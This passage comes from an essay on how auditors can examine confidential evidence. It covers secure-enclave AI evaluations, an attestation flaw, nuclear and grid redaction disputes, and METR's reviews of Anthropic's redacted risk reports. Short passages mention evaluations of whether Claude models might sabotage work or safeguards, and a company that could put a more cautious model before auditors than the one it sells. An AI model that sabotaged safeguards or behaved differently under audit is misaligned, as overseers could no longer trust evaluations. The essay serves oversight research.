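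If the query runs on the company's computers, the auditor has to trust the company that the program ran unaltered on the real and complete data. A secure enclave can remove part of the need for that trust. It is a protected area of a computer that encrypts its memory so even the machine's owner cannot read it. The manufacturer builds a unique secret into each chip, and the chip derives a key for signing messages from it.

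Remote attestation uses that key to show a distant user what is running in the enclave. The chip computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each layer of software as it loads, then signs a report listing the hashes. The user checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with those of the software they expect. The report must also include a random number sent by the user, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. The user sends their data only after making these checks.

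An enclave that meets these conditions is a kind of information barrier and has the same two problems of trust. The company has to certify that the auditor's program will not copy the weights out, and the auditor has to authenticate the software that will handle the test questions. Each could do this by reading all the code, but the code may contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code, provided that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

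#### Two pilots

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports a first trial in 2024 by OpenMined and staff of UK AISI and Anthropic. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for UK AISI's confidential questions. The exercise took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run. The trial tested the procedure but, as OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges, did not protect any real secrets.

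*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), published on 27 August 2026, describes a second trial, in which outsiders tested one of Google's own models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used unreleased questions from the AILuminate safety benchmark that no model had ever processed, covering subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran another test with its own questions about harmful content in the local context. Google sent the model's weights into an enclave on its cloud service, and the evaluators sent in their encrypted questions. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers, so Google saw neither the questions nor the answers.

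The technical report on the pilot gives no scores, so it is evidence about the method but not about the model's safety. It also describes gaps in the method. Removing all of Google's proprietary functions from the model's code would have taken too much engineering, so the evaluators could not inspect some of the code that handled their questions. Outsiders could not rebuild an identical copy of the enclave's operating system for comparison. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

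In theory, data in an enclave stays secret unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude. Here the cloud provider also owned the model under test and helped to confirm that the enclave was genuine. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement. That seems reasonable for preventing an accidental leak into training data, but it would give much less protection against a company determined to cheat. Running the enclave on another firm's cloud and having an independent service check the report would help.

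The model was also small enough to run on a single processor. Larger models need many, and the 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between the processors could leak information about the model.

#### The attestation flaw of July 2026

Attestation can also fail in a way that neither pilot was designed to detect. In July 2026, SC Media UK's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reported that attackers could divert a connection meant for a genuine enclave, so that the user's computer receives a valid report from a real enclave but sends its encrypted data to a different machine. The report proves that a trustworthy enclave exists, but not that the user is connected to it. In an audit, the secret questions could go to a machine that anyone might control, even though every check appeared to succeed.

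*Why your RA-TLS private key is the weakest link* credits the finding to Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, who studied systems that carry out attestation during the handshake, the opening exchange in which two computers set up an encrypted connection. *Intra-handshake Attestation* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, the internet standards body, lists seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection and gives a formal proof that all seven are insecure. The affected products included Meta's system for processing WhatsApp messages privately. According to an earlier version of the IETF draft, within weeks one proposed standard had been withdrawn by its writers, and the maintainers of a widely shared implementation had archived their code. Standards work has since shifted towards attestation after the handshake.

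One of the seven insecure methods combines a random number from the user with the server's public key. Trask and colleagues' framework puts the same two items in its attestation report. The flaw depends on when in the connection the check takes place, so this similarity does not show that the Gemini pilot was vulnerable. An auditor planning to use an enclave should ask about the timing of the check before sending any questions.

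Repairing the flaw would still leave an AI version of the reference-warhead problem, because a company could put a more cautious model in the enclave than the one it sells. Attestation can show which software ran, and a hash can record which weights the company loaded, but neither shows that customers are using those weights. The auditor could send some harmless questions to both models and compare the answers, or ask the company to attest its public service as well.

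### Questions that have no agreed test

All these methods require both sides to write down in advance the question and the result that would count as failure. For example, they can test whether a model gives a usable answer to more than 2 per cent of a fixed set of 500 dangerous requests, or whether its training data contain any of a specified set of documents. An auditor cannot specify such a test to find out why an incident happened or whether the company has overlooked a risk, because the answer may lie in something nobody thought to ask about.

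The gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters shows that a query can miss a problem if it isn't detailed enough. If an auditor had asked how many messages the filters checked each day on each platform, the answer for the contractor platforms would have been zero, and the gap might have been found months earlier. But the daily total across all platforms would probably have looked normal. To ask for the breakdown, the auditor would have needed mock data with a column for the platform.

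An auditor could get further by starting with broad queries and following up on odd results. This soon becomes slow if the company has to approve each query. At the pace of the 2024 trial, a hundred queries would take about 45 hours of discussion, though the two sides could approve whole classes of query at once. The follow-up queries also reveal the auditor's suspicions to the company. As with a movable threshold, a long series of individually harmless answers can together reveal the secret. After a result of zero, the auditor would also want to see the configuration history and talk to the engineer who set the flag, which can't be done through a query.

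Even a narrow test depends on this kind of wider knowledge. In a further British-Norwegian exercise in 2010, the host would not describe how the warhead containers were built and gave the inspectors no plans of the building. The inspectors could not tell whether the seals would work or whether the host could fool the radiation detector, so they left without a suitable plan for using the detector. The UK-Norway Initiative concluded that the two sides need to exchange a lot of background information, and probably visit the site several times, before formal inspections begin. AI auditors would likewise need to read internal documents and interview staff before they could decide which tests to run in an enclave.

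## What may be published after an audit

Auditors read internal documents and interview staff, then must write for readers who have had no such access. Five arrangements determine how much those readers learn.

In a pre-publication review, the holder reads the auditor's draft. Some contracts let the holder point out only secrets and factual mistakes, and others let it change the wording or stop publication. Redaction removes particular passages. Delayed release holds back all or part of the text until a set date or event, such as the repair of a flaw. Summary findings give the auditor's conclusions without the supporting detail. A statement of materiality indicates whether the removed passages changed the auditor's conclusion.

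| | Who decides | Ground | By when | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-publication review | Holder comments; the contract settles who has the last word | Secrets and errors; under a veto, anything | Any deadline in the contract | Rarely any |
| Redaction | Holder under a private contract; regulator for legally protected information | Public danger, national security or commercial value | Before publication | Disclosure request, then court, against a regulator; usually none against a company |
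| Delayed release | Auditor or regulator, preferably under a rule set beforehand | A weakness is still open | A fixed date, or the repair | Depends on the rule |
| Summary findings | Auditor and holder together, or the regulator | The details are dangerous but the conclusion is not | With the full report or instead of it | Request for the full text |
| Statement of materiality | Auditor | Readers cannot judge the gap themselves | With the report | None, unless somebody else reads the full text |

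If a finding stays secret until the holder repairs the flaw, the holder can delay publication by repairing slowly. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, avoids this by publishing the details of a flaw 90 days after telling the maker, even if no repair exists. If the maker repairs the flaw in time, the team normally waits another 30 days so that users can install the update. Since 2025 it has also announced which product is affected within about a week of reporting a flaw. Ninety days suits software because makers can update it remotely, but a reactor operator may need years to rebuild a wall. A method for producing a pathogen would be unsafe to publish after any waiting period.

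### Security inspections at nuclear plants

The NRC publishes most of its safety inspection reports in full. If inspectors find that a plant neglected a cooling pump, anyone can read what was wrong and how the NRC graded it, on a scale from green (least serious) through white and yellow to red. In 2004 the NRC stopped publishing the results of security inspections. Since 2006 it has released the cover letters of the security reports, which include the plant's name and show whether inspectors found violations and whether any was worse than green. The letters generally don't show whether a finding was white or red, or whether it concerned a fence or the guards' training.

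At least every three years, a mock attack force tests each nuclear plant's guards. The law requires the NRC to report the results to Congress every year in a classified and an unclassified version. The unclassified version gives totals for the industry, including the number of exercises in which the attackers "destroyed" a full set of the equipment that prevents damage to the reactor core. It does not identify the plants where this happened.

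The NRC itself decides what to publish, and it withholds some details because an adversary could use them. An operator can contest the grade of a finding, while a member of the public can only file a disclosure request. According to the NRC, inspectors who find a serious weakness do not leave until the plant has at least a temporary remedy. Once the plant has made a permanent repair, the case for hiding the finding's exact grade is fairly weak, because an attacker cannot learn where to go from a grade such as "white" or "yellow".

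Keeping results confidential can also hide a regulator's mistakes. In 2007 a guard at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania filmed colleagues asleep on duty. A former security manager had written to the NRC about sleeping guards months earlier, and the NRC had closed the matter without confirming the allegation. It sent a special inspection team only after a television station told it about the video, and later fined the operator $65,000. Without the video, the public would probably not have learned that the NRC's first inquiry had failed.

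### Naming utilities that break grid-security rules

When a US utility breaks one of the grid's cyber-security standards, NERC can propose a penalty and file a notice with FERC. The penalty takes effect after 30 days unless FERC reviews it. FERC's rules ordinarily make these notices public, including the violator's name, unless disclosure would endanger the grid. From about 2010, NERC relied on this exception to replace names in cyber-security cases with "unidentified registered entity", while still publishing redacted accounts of the violations.

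Some utilities left unnamed in penalty filings were later identified. In February 2018 NERC filed a $2.7 million penalty against an unnamed utility after records of more than 30,000 of its devices had been exposed on the internet for 70 days. Michael Mabee, a private researcher who writes about grid security, requested the name under the Freedom of Information Act. Later that year FERC released the name, Pacific Gas and Electric of California.

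On 25 January 2019, NERC filed notice of a $10 million penalty, then its largest for cyber-security violations, against a group of related companies. The notice covered 127 violations, of which NERC rated 13 as serious risks, 62 as moderate and 52 as minimal. The public version ran to hundreds of pages but did not name the companies. About a week later, the trade publication E&E News reported that the violator was Duke Energy, one of the country's largest utilities. The consumer group Public Citizen pressed FERC to confirm the name. Mabee was meanwhile requesting the names in more than 200 earlier cases, and FERC decided each case separately, releasing some names and withholding others.

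In August 2019 the staffs of FERC and NERC proposed a different division between public and confidential information in a joint white paper. The utility's name, previously withheld, would appear in a public cover letter to each notice, along with the standards the utility had broken and the size of the penalty. The description of the violation and its repair would no longer be public.

Supporters of naming argued that customers, investors and state regulators cannot hold a utility to account without knowing its name. They also thought the cover letter would give attackers little help. Each standard covers many separate requirements, and utilities have usually fixed a violation by the time NERC files the notice. There is a precedent in the NRC's cover letters, which have identified plants with security findings for years.

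Utilities and their trade associations replied that a utility's name shows attackers where to look, and the number of the violated standard hints at what to look for. A long list of violations may also suggest that a company is badly run and would remain an attractive target even after fixing them. They also argued that utilities report most violations themselves and might become less forthcoming if doing so led to press coverage. NERC can partly offset that effect, because it already counts self-reporting as a reason to reduce a penalty.

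In their second white paper, in September 2020, the staffs sided with the utilities. They concluded that the earlier proposal would not protect the grid well enough and recommended withholding the entire notice. Under the resulting policy, NERC files these notices as CEII, and neither body posts even a redacted version. Anyone who wants a particular notice has to request it and, if FERC refuses, appeal. FERC still publishes anonymized lessons from its own cyber-security audits each year.

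This policy went further than most of the utilities' arguments justified. The utilities objected mainly to the publication of names, but the policy also withheld the anonymous accounts, which other utilities and their auditors could have learned from. The best reason for withholding the accounts is that their details can help readers identify the utility. No public evidence shows that Pacific Gas and Electric or Duke was attacked because it had been named, although attackers seldom explain how they choose targets. Naming a utility a fixed time after it had proved its repairs would have addressed much of the objection, but not the concern about companies with poor records.

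### Four tests for an AI company's redactions

No regulator rules on what an AI company removes from its own risk report, so readers depend on an outsider who has seen both versions. Anthropic asked METR to play this part in 2025, for a report on whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage work or safeguards. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) applies four tests:

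- **Scope:** what kinds of information did the company remove, and how much?
- **Justification:** do the company's stated reasons fit the passages?
- **Balance:** do the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency?
- **Materiality:** do the redactions bear on any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report?

The 2025 redactions were fairly small and covered subjects such as how Anthropic filters training data and how its models differ across generations. Anthropic marked each one where it occurred, and METR confirmed this, which gave readers some assurance that the unmarked text was complete. METR considered only a few of the redactions material, those concerning how Anthropic had ruled out dramatic differences in capability between Opus 4 and both an earlier model and Opus 4.1. METR agreed that Anthropic's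 estimates should stay secret but asked for a summary. The final report then disclosed that Anthropic had shared an estimate of the growth in "effective compute", a measure that counts better algorithms as extra computing power. A company can therefore properly withhold a figure that is important to a conclusion, provided that readers know what kind of figure it is.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) applies the same tests to the report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had removed five passages, labelling four as intellectual property and one as public safety. METR broadly accepted the labels but corrected two. One "intellectual property" passage contained none, though it was commercially sensitive, and the public-safety passage also concerned operational security. On balance, METR thought that publishing any of the five would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without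 adding much to the public's understanding of the risk, although Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little harm. The redacted information did not greatly influence METR's conclusions.

That last statement is more useful than the materiality test as METR words it. The test covers only disagreements, so a hidden passage that had persuaded METR to agree with Anthropic would not count.

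The tests also apply only to what the company wrote down and then removed. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions in private, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave those answers out of the report. Some of the answers changed METR's assessment. METR dropped an objection about the model's willingness to help with safety research after Anthropic explained what had caused a change in behaviour. Anthropic also told METR that its tests of covert sabotage had methodological problems and that the model had probably performed worse than reported. This slightly reduced METR's worry about the model's abilities but made METR slightly more suspicious of the report's other experiments.

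The number of redactions in a report is a poor measure of how much a company has withheld, because the company can avoid redactions by leaving sensitive material out from the start. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that had no specific redactions for METR to comment on. That part still relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and monitoring for signs of faster research. In May, METR (2026) found that this part did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey had too small a sample and poorly framed questions.

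Anthropic's rights over METR's own text have varied. It could veto the March review but asked only for one rephrasing, to reveal less about changes in scale and training between two models. METR wanted future reviews to allow redactions without a general veto. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) still reported a veto, under terms older than Anthropic's newer arrangements for evaluators. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic commented. For a September summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) wrote the first draft, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR let the four companies decide which non-public evidence it could disclose but gave them no editorial control.

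The power to veto a report can influence it even when unused, if the auditor softens the text to avoid a veto. Readers would see no redaction, and the auditor might not notice softening the text.

### The assessment of November 2026

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they did the work of about two and a half full-time people, held around fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

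METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses in its opening note that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information was confidential and could accelerate other AI developers. METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The withheld items included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR found some of them hard to describe without revealing confidential information.

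The main evidence that remains public is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. METR estimated that since October 2025 the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Someone with only these figures could reasonably conclude that progress had sped up, although the lowest estimate, 1.1, would mean it hardly had. The estimate that AI caused 80 per cent of the acceleration has much less public support, because benchmark scores don't show why models improve faster.

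The four tests therefore give quite different results for these redactions than for those in March. The redactions covered most of the best evidence and were plainly material. On justification, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it. METR did comment on the effect, writing that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic's reason also combines two grounds that METR had asked it to label carefully in March. Faster rivals would harm Anthropic's business, and people who think the whole industry is moving too fast would also see them as a danger to the public.

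Anthropic's August risk report shows how much can depend on the private text. Brinsa reports that the public version described AI as speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. Although the numbers are close, the difference in wording matters because Anthropic's early-warning threshold is a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

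### Relying on evidence that others have read

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, published *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) six weeks before the November assessment appeared. She argues that outside scientists will generally have to trust that evaluators are not lying, but that as far as possible they should not have to trust an evaluator's judgement on difficult scientific questions. Published evidence also lets outsiders tell a rigorous evaluator from a lenient one. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators to share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" where Anthropic cannot publish information itself. The November assessment gave readers its conclusions but only part of the evidence.

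Readers can rely more on such a conclusion when it involves less judgement. If an auditor reports that a safety filter was running on every platform on 1 March, any competent person with the same logs would report the same thing, so readers need to trust only the auditor's honesty and care. Estimating AI's share of a research speed-up takes more judgement. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to put it together. Another capable team might have estimated 50 per cent from the same files.

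For conclusions of the simpler kind, readers can rely on an auditor who discloses:

1. where the holder removed something, what kind of information it was, the holder's ground, and whether the auditor agrees with it;
2. what the auditor would have concluded from the public evidence alone, beside its actual conclusion;
3. any important evidence it requested but did not get, including checks that the holder stopped;
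4. who could edit or veto the text, who paid for the work, and any conflicts of interest;
5. other reasonable readings of the evidence, and any disagreement within the audit team.

METR did much of this in November. It disclosed that Anthropic had dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, and that METR had taken no payment from Anthropic. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Bot Mutiny also notes that METR acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies. The second item on the list would have added the most. The published index estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR's overall judgement from roughly 1.3 to 3. The two ranges measure somewhat different things, so readers cannot use them to work out how much the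 hidden evidence changed METR's judgement.

People also tend to leave out such disclosures when they repeat a finding. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports the doubling but doesn't mention the redactions or that the result applies only to well-specified tasks. An auditor can guard against this by putting the main limitation in the same sentence as the result.

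Where a conclusion depends on judgement, even full disclosure by the auditor is not enough, and a second qualified reader with no ties to the holder or the auditor should see the evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the November redactions as a condition of getting any report, but suggests that Congress subpoena the full text. A committee of the British Parliament has already asked for it. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland refused on 4 December 2026, while accepting that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, arguing that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the material but does not rule out showing it to the committee in confidence, and asked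 for a copy by 11 December.

Anthropic has some reason to hesitate. METR signed a contract, but a parliamentary committee can decide what evidence to publish, and parliamentary privilege would make a confidentiality agreement hard to enforce against it. The committee's members would also need technical help to judge the report. They could appoint an independent expert to read the full report on Anthropic's premises and tell them whether the withheld evidence supports METR's conclusions. The committee would then not need to hold a copy.

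## When does secrecy make a technology safer?

Anthropic, the NRC and the electric utilities all say that withholding some of their evidence makes people safer. Whether they are right depends on the document. The argument for keeping an item from the public while showing it to auditors has four premises:

1. The item would materially help an attacker.
2. The attacker could not easily get it elsewhere.
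3. The harm that secrecy prevents is greater than the benefit of letting outsiders look for flaws.
4. Showing the item to selected auditors keeps most of that benefit and adds little risk.

If either of the first two is false, secrecy achieves nothing and the holder may as well publish. If the third is false, the holder should publish despite the danger. If only the fourth is false, telling only some people is not useful, so the holder has to tell either everyone or no one.

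### What attackers can find elsewhere

After the attacks of September 2001, US agencies hurriedly took maps and site descriptions off their websites. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which makes maps for the armed forces, asked the research organisation RAND how much such material would help terrorists. RAND's summary of its findings, *Publicly Available Federal Geospatial Information of Little Unique Use to Terrorists* (2004), concludes that the material would give terrorists little they could not get elsewhere.

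One group of researchers planned imaginary attacks on infrastructure, military bases and cultural sites, and so worked out what attackers need to know. Another group searched more than 5,000 federal web pages and found 465 programmes and offices that published geographical information. It then picked the 629 datasets from these sources that seemed most likely to contain sensitive information about a critical site.

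Working alone, RAND's map specialists first thought that 493 of the datasets, or 78 per cent, might be useful to an attacker. They then went through the list with the colleagues who had planned the attacks. Only 36 datasets, under 6 per cent, still looked useful, and none was essential to an attack. Finally, the researchers looked for the same information elsewhere and found that only four datasets, or 0.6 per cent, were both useful and hard to replace.

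A federal website gave the position and water depth of an oil platform off California and showed a picture of it. RAND found the same facts in commercial nautical charts and on a county planning site, and another picture in a scuba-diving magazine.

The fall from 78 to 6 per cent is the result most directly relevant to access regimes, because it shows that people who knew the data well but had not planned an attack greatly overestimated the danger. The engineer or manager who marks a document as sensitive is usually in the same position. Agencies had by then withdrawn 39 of the datasets, including the only four that RAND thought might warrant withdrawal.

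These percentages are expert judgements, and RAND rated two of the four datasets without opening them because they were password-protected. The study also left out information that had never been public and new secrets that someone might produce by combining datasets. Combining them took a skilled person days in 2004 and now takes a language model minutes. People can therefore discover more secrets without a leak, but a single leaked detail can also more easily supply the last fact needed to work out a secret.

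RAND found that information for choosing a target is abundant, except where it reveals a hidden choke point, such as a little-known weak spot in a power grid. The information needed to plan an attack, such as details of a site's internal layout and current security, is scarce. The study is therefore a good reason to doubt a claim that a plant's location is sensitive, but a poor reason to doubt the same claim about its alarm wiring, which is closer to what auditors mostly ask for.

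### Ciphers, guards and walls

Cryptographers are more sceptical of secrecy. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the equipment. Only the key, a short secret that users can change, should need protection. Too many people know a cipher's design for it to stay secret for long, and replacing the design costs far more than changing the key. Publishing the design also lets friendly experts look for weaknesses before an enemy does. The US government chose its current standard cipher in 2000 after an open contest in which cryptographers tried to break one another's entries.

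People often say that there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers say that "loose lips sink ships". In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the law professor Peter Swire (2004) tries to work out when each slogan is right. His model compares how much disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Publishing a program's source code helps attackers little, since they can probe the program anyway, and it gives defenders thousands of unpaid reviewers. Revealing a troop ship's route helps the enemy a great deal, and no outsider is in a position to suggest a better one. The model ranks its variables only as high or low, as Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) notes.

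Swire also asks how long a hidden defence remains useful. Secrecy works best when attackers seldom try, learn little from each attempt and cannot share what they learn, and when defenders can change the defence before the next attempt. A raid on a reactor is hard to mount, and raiders who run into an unexpected barrier will probably not get a second chance. Somebody attacking a chatbot can try a thousand phrasings in an evening, learn from every refusal and post the successful one online. Secrecy about the design of a chatbot's filter therefore stays useful for less time than secrecy about a reactor's barrier, although banning suspicious accounts can prolong it by making each attempt harder.

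Dave Aitel (2004), of the security firm Immunity, objected on a mailing list to Swire's view that computer and physical security do not differ in kind. He argued that you notice if someone steals your chair but may not notice if someone hacks you. This is a gap in Swire's model, because defenders cannot change a defence in time if they do not know it has failed. It also strengthens the case for letting outsiders examine software, since the owner may be the last to learn of a flaw.

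Kerckhoffs's principle is advice to designers to build systems that do not depend on secrecy. Publishing the weaknesses of an existing system can still do harm, because repairs to physical plant can take years and some weaknesses, such as a reactor's low-lying site, cannot be repaired. Some of a plant's secrets, such as patrol times and duress codes, work like keys, because the old ones are of little use to an attacker once guards change them. The thickness of a wall is more like the design of a cipher, because a good wall should stop even an attacker who knows how thick it is. The difficult cases are weaknesses that the operator can neither change quickly nor defend well once people know about them.

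### The dam above the Oconee reactors

The Oconee nuclear plant in South Carolina has a weakness of this kind. Duke Energy's three reactors there stand about 11 miles downstream of the Jocassee Dam, a 385-foot earth and rock structure. *NRC Relicensing Crisis at Oconee Nuclear Station* (Mitman, 2021) describes what might happen if the dam failed. Mitman, a retired NRC risk analyst, wrote the report for two groups opposing the plant's relicensing, but much of it comes from the NRC's and Duke's own documents.

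The turbine building contains parts of the emergency cooling system and is not watertight. A separate building holds backup equipment for shutting down the reactors. In 1983, Duke calculated that a dam failure would put 4.7 feet of water around the plant, and it built walls about five feet high at the entrances to the backup building. In 1992, a new Duke study predicted about 16.5 feet of water, enough to disable every system needed to shut down all three reactors and keep them stable.

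Duke maintained that such a failure was not credible. Its 1995 risk analysis put the chance of the dam failing without an earthquake or an extreme storm at 1.3 in 100,000 a year. In a 2012 email, an NRC engineer cited a rate about twenty times higher, 2.8 in 10,000 a year, for a dam built to ordinary margins. Over twenty years, the chance of failure would be about 1 in 3,800 at Duke's rate and about 1 in 180 at the engineer's. The right figure depends on whether Jocassee is much better built than comparable dams, and many engineers outside Duke and the NRC could have given an opinion on that.

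The NRC was worried too. Its *Oconee Flood Protection and the Jocassee Dam Hazard*, a draft memo marked as security-related, said the plant did not appear to have adequate protection and gave reasons for letting it run until the end of 2010. According to Mitman, a January 2011 safety evaluation required Duke to add flood protection. In July 2011, four months after a tsunami caused the Fukushima meltdowns in Japan, the NRC engineer Richard Perkins and colleagues completed a wider study of dams upstream of American reactors and found a larger risk than expected.

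The NRC published a heavily redacted version of the study in March 2012. According to HuffPost's *Flood Threat To Nuclear Plants Covered Up By Regulators, NRC Whistleblower Claims* (2012), Perkins complained to the agency's inspector general that September that officials had falsely invoked security to hide how long they had known of the danger. His colleague Lawrence Criscione wrote to the NRC's chairman, Allison Macfarlane, and copied in congressional staff. In the letter, *Inadequately Sized Flood Wall at Oconee Nuclear Station* (2012), he wrote that most of the Oconee documents were stamped "Security-Related Information", but that those he had read discussed natural causes and construction flaws, and none mentioned terrorism, sabotage or intruders.

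Criscione argued that safety and security need separate remedies. If terrorists might attack the dam, the government should quietly guard it, and should have started doing so within months of learning of the danger in 2006. The reactors, he said, need a higher flood wall regardless of what might make the dam fail. He admitted he had never worked on the issue and had only read the files quickly, so some of his claims about what the NRC had left undone were conjecture.

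The NRC said publicly that the study had identified no immediate safety concern and that plants have protection against serious but very rare floods. It had begun a formal investigation and added dam failures to its post-Fukushima work. Claims Journal (2012) reported that the NRC said it had removed passages to protect infrastructure that could become a target. Its formal grounds also included commercial confidentiality. A spokesman declined to discuss Perkins's complaint but told HuffPost that the agency had coordinated the redactions with the Department of Homeland Security, FERC and the Army Corps of Engineers. An unnamed NRC engineer told the same reporter that Homeland Security had approved release without any redactions. The advocacy group PEER, announcing a lawsuit over the records, said that all three bodies had consented to release, which would not contradict the NRC's statement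 that it had coordinated the redactions with them.

The NRC's security argument has some force. Knowing that breaching one dam could cause three reactors to melt down would help an attacker, and this knowledge resembles the hidden choke point that RAND treated as an exception. But maps already show that the plant is below the dam. Details such as how many hours the operators would have are harder to find. The NRC also seems to have done little to test its argument. In an email that the NRC later released, a staff member complained that the agency had withheld information about the issue for five years on the basis of informal judgements, and that he could find no detailed analysis of a terrorist attack on the dam.

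The legal basis was also weak in places. The NRC cited the exemption for law-enforcement records whose release could endanger life when it withheld part of a plan for communicating with the public about the flooding. The requester appealed, pointing out that nothing in the document suggested it was compiled for law enforcement.

An unredacted copy of the study leaked, and Duke told HuffPost that the plant was safe and would become safer under new industry standards. According to ENR's *Duke Devising Contingency Shutdown Plan for Oconee Unit*, the NRC released more than 90 documents after a freedom-of-information request. They showed that the agency had raised the danger as early as 1977. In 2017 the U.S. Office of Special Counsel, the federal office that handles whistleblowers' disclosures, reported to the White House and Congress. According to its *Despite Safety Assurances, Whistleblower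 Concerns About Flood Risks at Nuclear Power Plants* (2017), the NRC's own investigation found that 19 nuclear stations had failed to protect against flooding.

Publicity achieved less than the whistleblowers hoped. Mitman wrote in 2021 that Duke had still not fully carried out the measures in the 2011 evaluation, and that the NRC had neither enforced nor withdrawn them. But the released documents gave outsiders material to argue with, and the two groups used them to challenge Duke's application to run the plant into the 2050s.

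Then the NRC began to withdraw some of the documents. Under an agreement with FERC, it can protect material in its files that may be CEII. In September 2024, the NRC replaced Duke's 2008 letter on flooding, which Mitman had cited as a public source, with a redacted version. In November it did the same with Criscione's email, removing the number of hours before the reactors would melt. Criscione called this "back classifying" in correspondence that the NRC's licensing board published. He had to file a disclosure request with his own employer to seek the parties' filings and the transcript of a hearing (Criscione, 2024, *FOIA Request for Oconee SLR documents*).

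The board refused the groups a full hearing in January 2025. Curran appealed on their behalf in *Brief on Appeal of LBP-25-01* (2025). She had read Duke's security plans two decades earlier, in the Catawba case. The two agencies renewed their agreement in April 2026, according to NRC's *Memoranda of Understanding* (2026).

Redacting a document that has been public for years fails the second premise almost by definition, because a determined attacker can look for old copies. It instead hinders residents and journalists who rely on the official file. The original redactions are harder to judge. On the available evidence, the NRC had a plausible reason to hide some timing details, but no good reason to hide that its engineers considered the flood protection inadequate.

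### How the substation study reached the press

The fourth premise is that a small group can keep a secret. In early 2013 FERC's chairman, Jon Wellinghoff, asked his staff to identify the substations whose loss would do the most damage to the American grid, to check earlier official warnings that attacks on a few sites could cause widespread blackouts. The staff produced maps and simulations, which a senior official described as "a very nice road map to someone planning such attacks". That April, gunmen disabled 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation in California.

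Wellinghoff wanted the industry to see the results so that it would protect the sites. Between June and October 2013, he and his staff briefed utilities, federal agencies and congressional staff. An official had asked him to use generic examples instead of real locations, but he had refused.

*U.S. Risks National Blackout From Small-Scale Attack* (Smith, 2014), published in the Wall Street Journal on 12 March 2014, reported FERC's finding that the loss of nine key substations could black out the country for weeks or months. The country has about 55,000 substations, according to WGBH's *Small-Scale Attacks Could Bring Down U.S. Power Grid, Report Says* (2014). The newspaper said that thirty were critical but did not print the list.

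In April 2014, the Department of Energy's inspector general warned in *Review of Internal Controls for Protecting Non-Public Information* that at least one presentation should have been classified from the start. But in August, the department's classification officials decided that it was not classified. They found that the scenarios assumed peak demand, the failure of several safety systems and no ability to repair the substations, and that even then the grid would break into separate islands, some of which would still have power.

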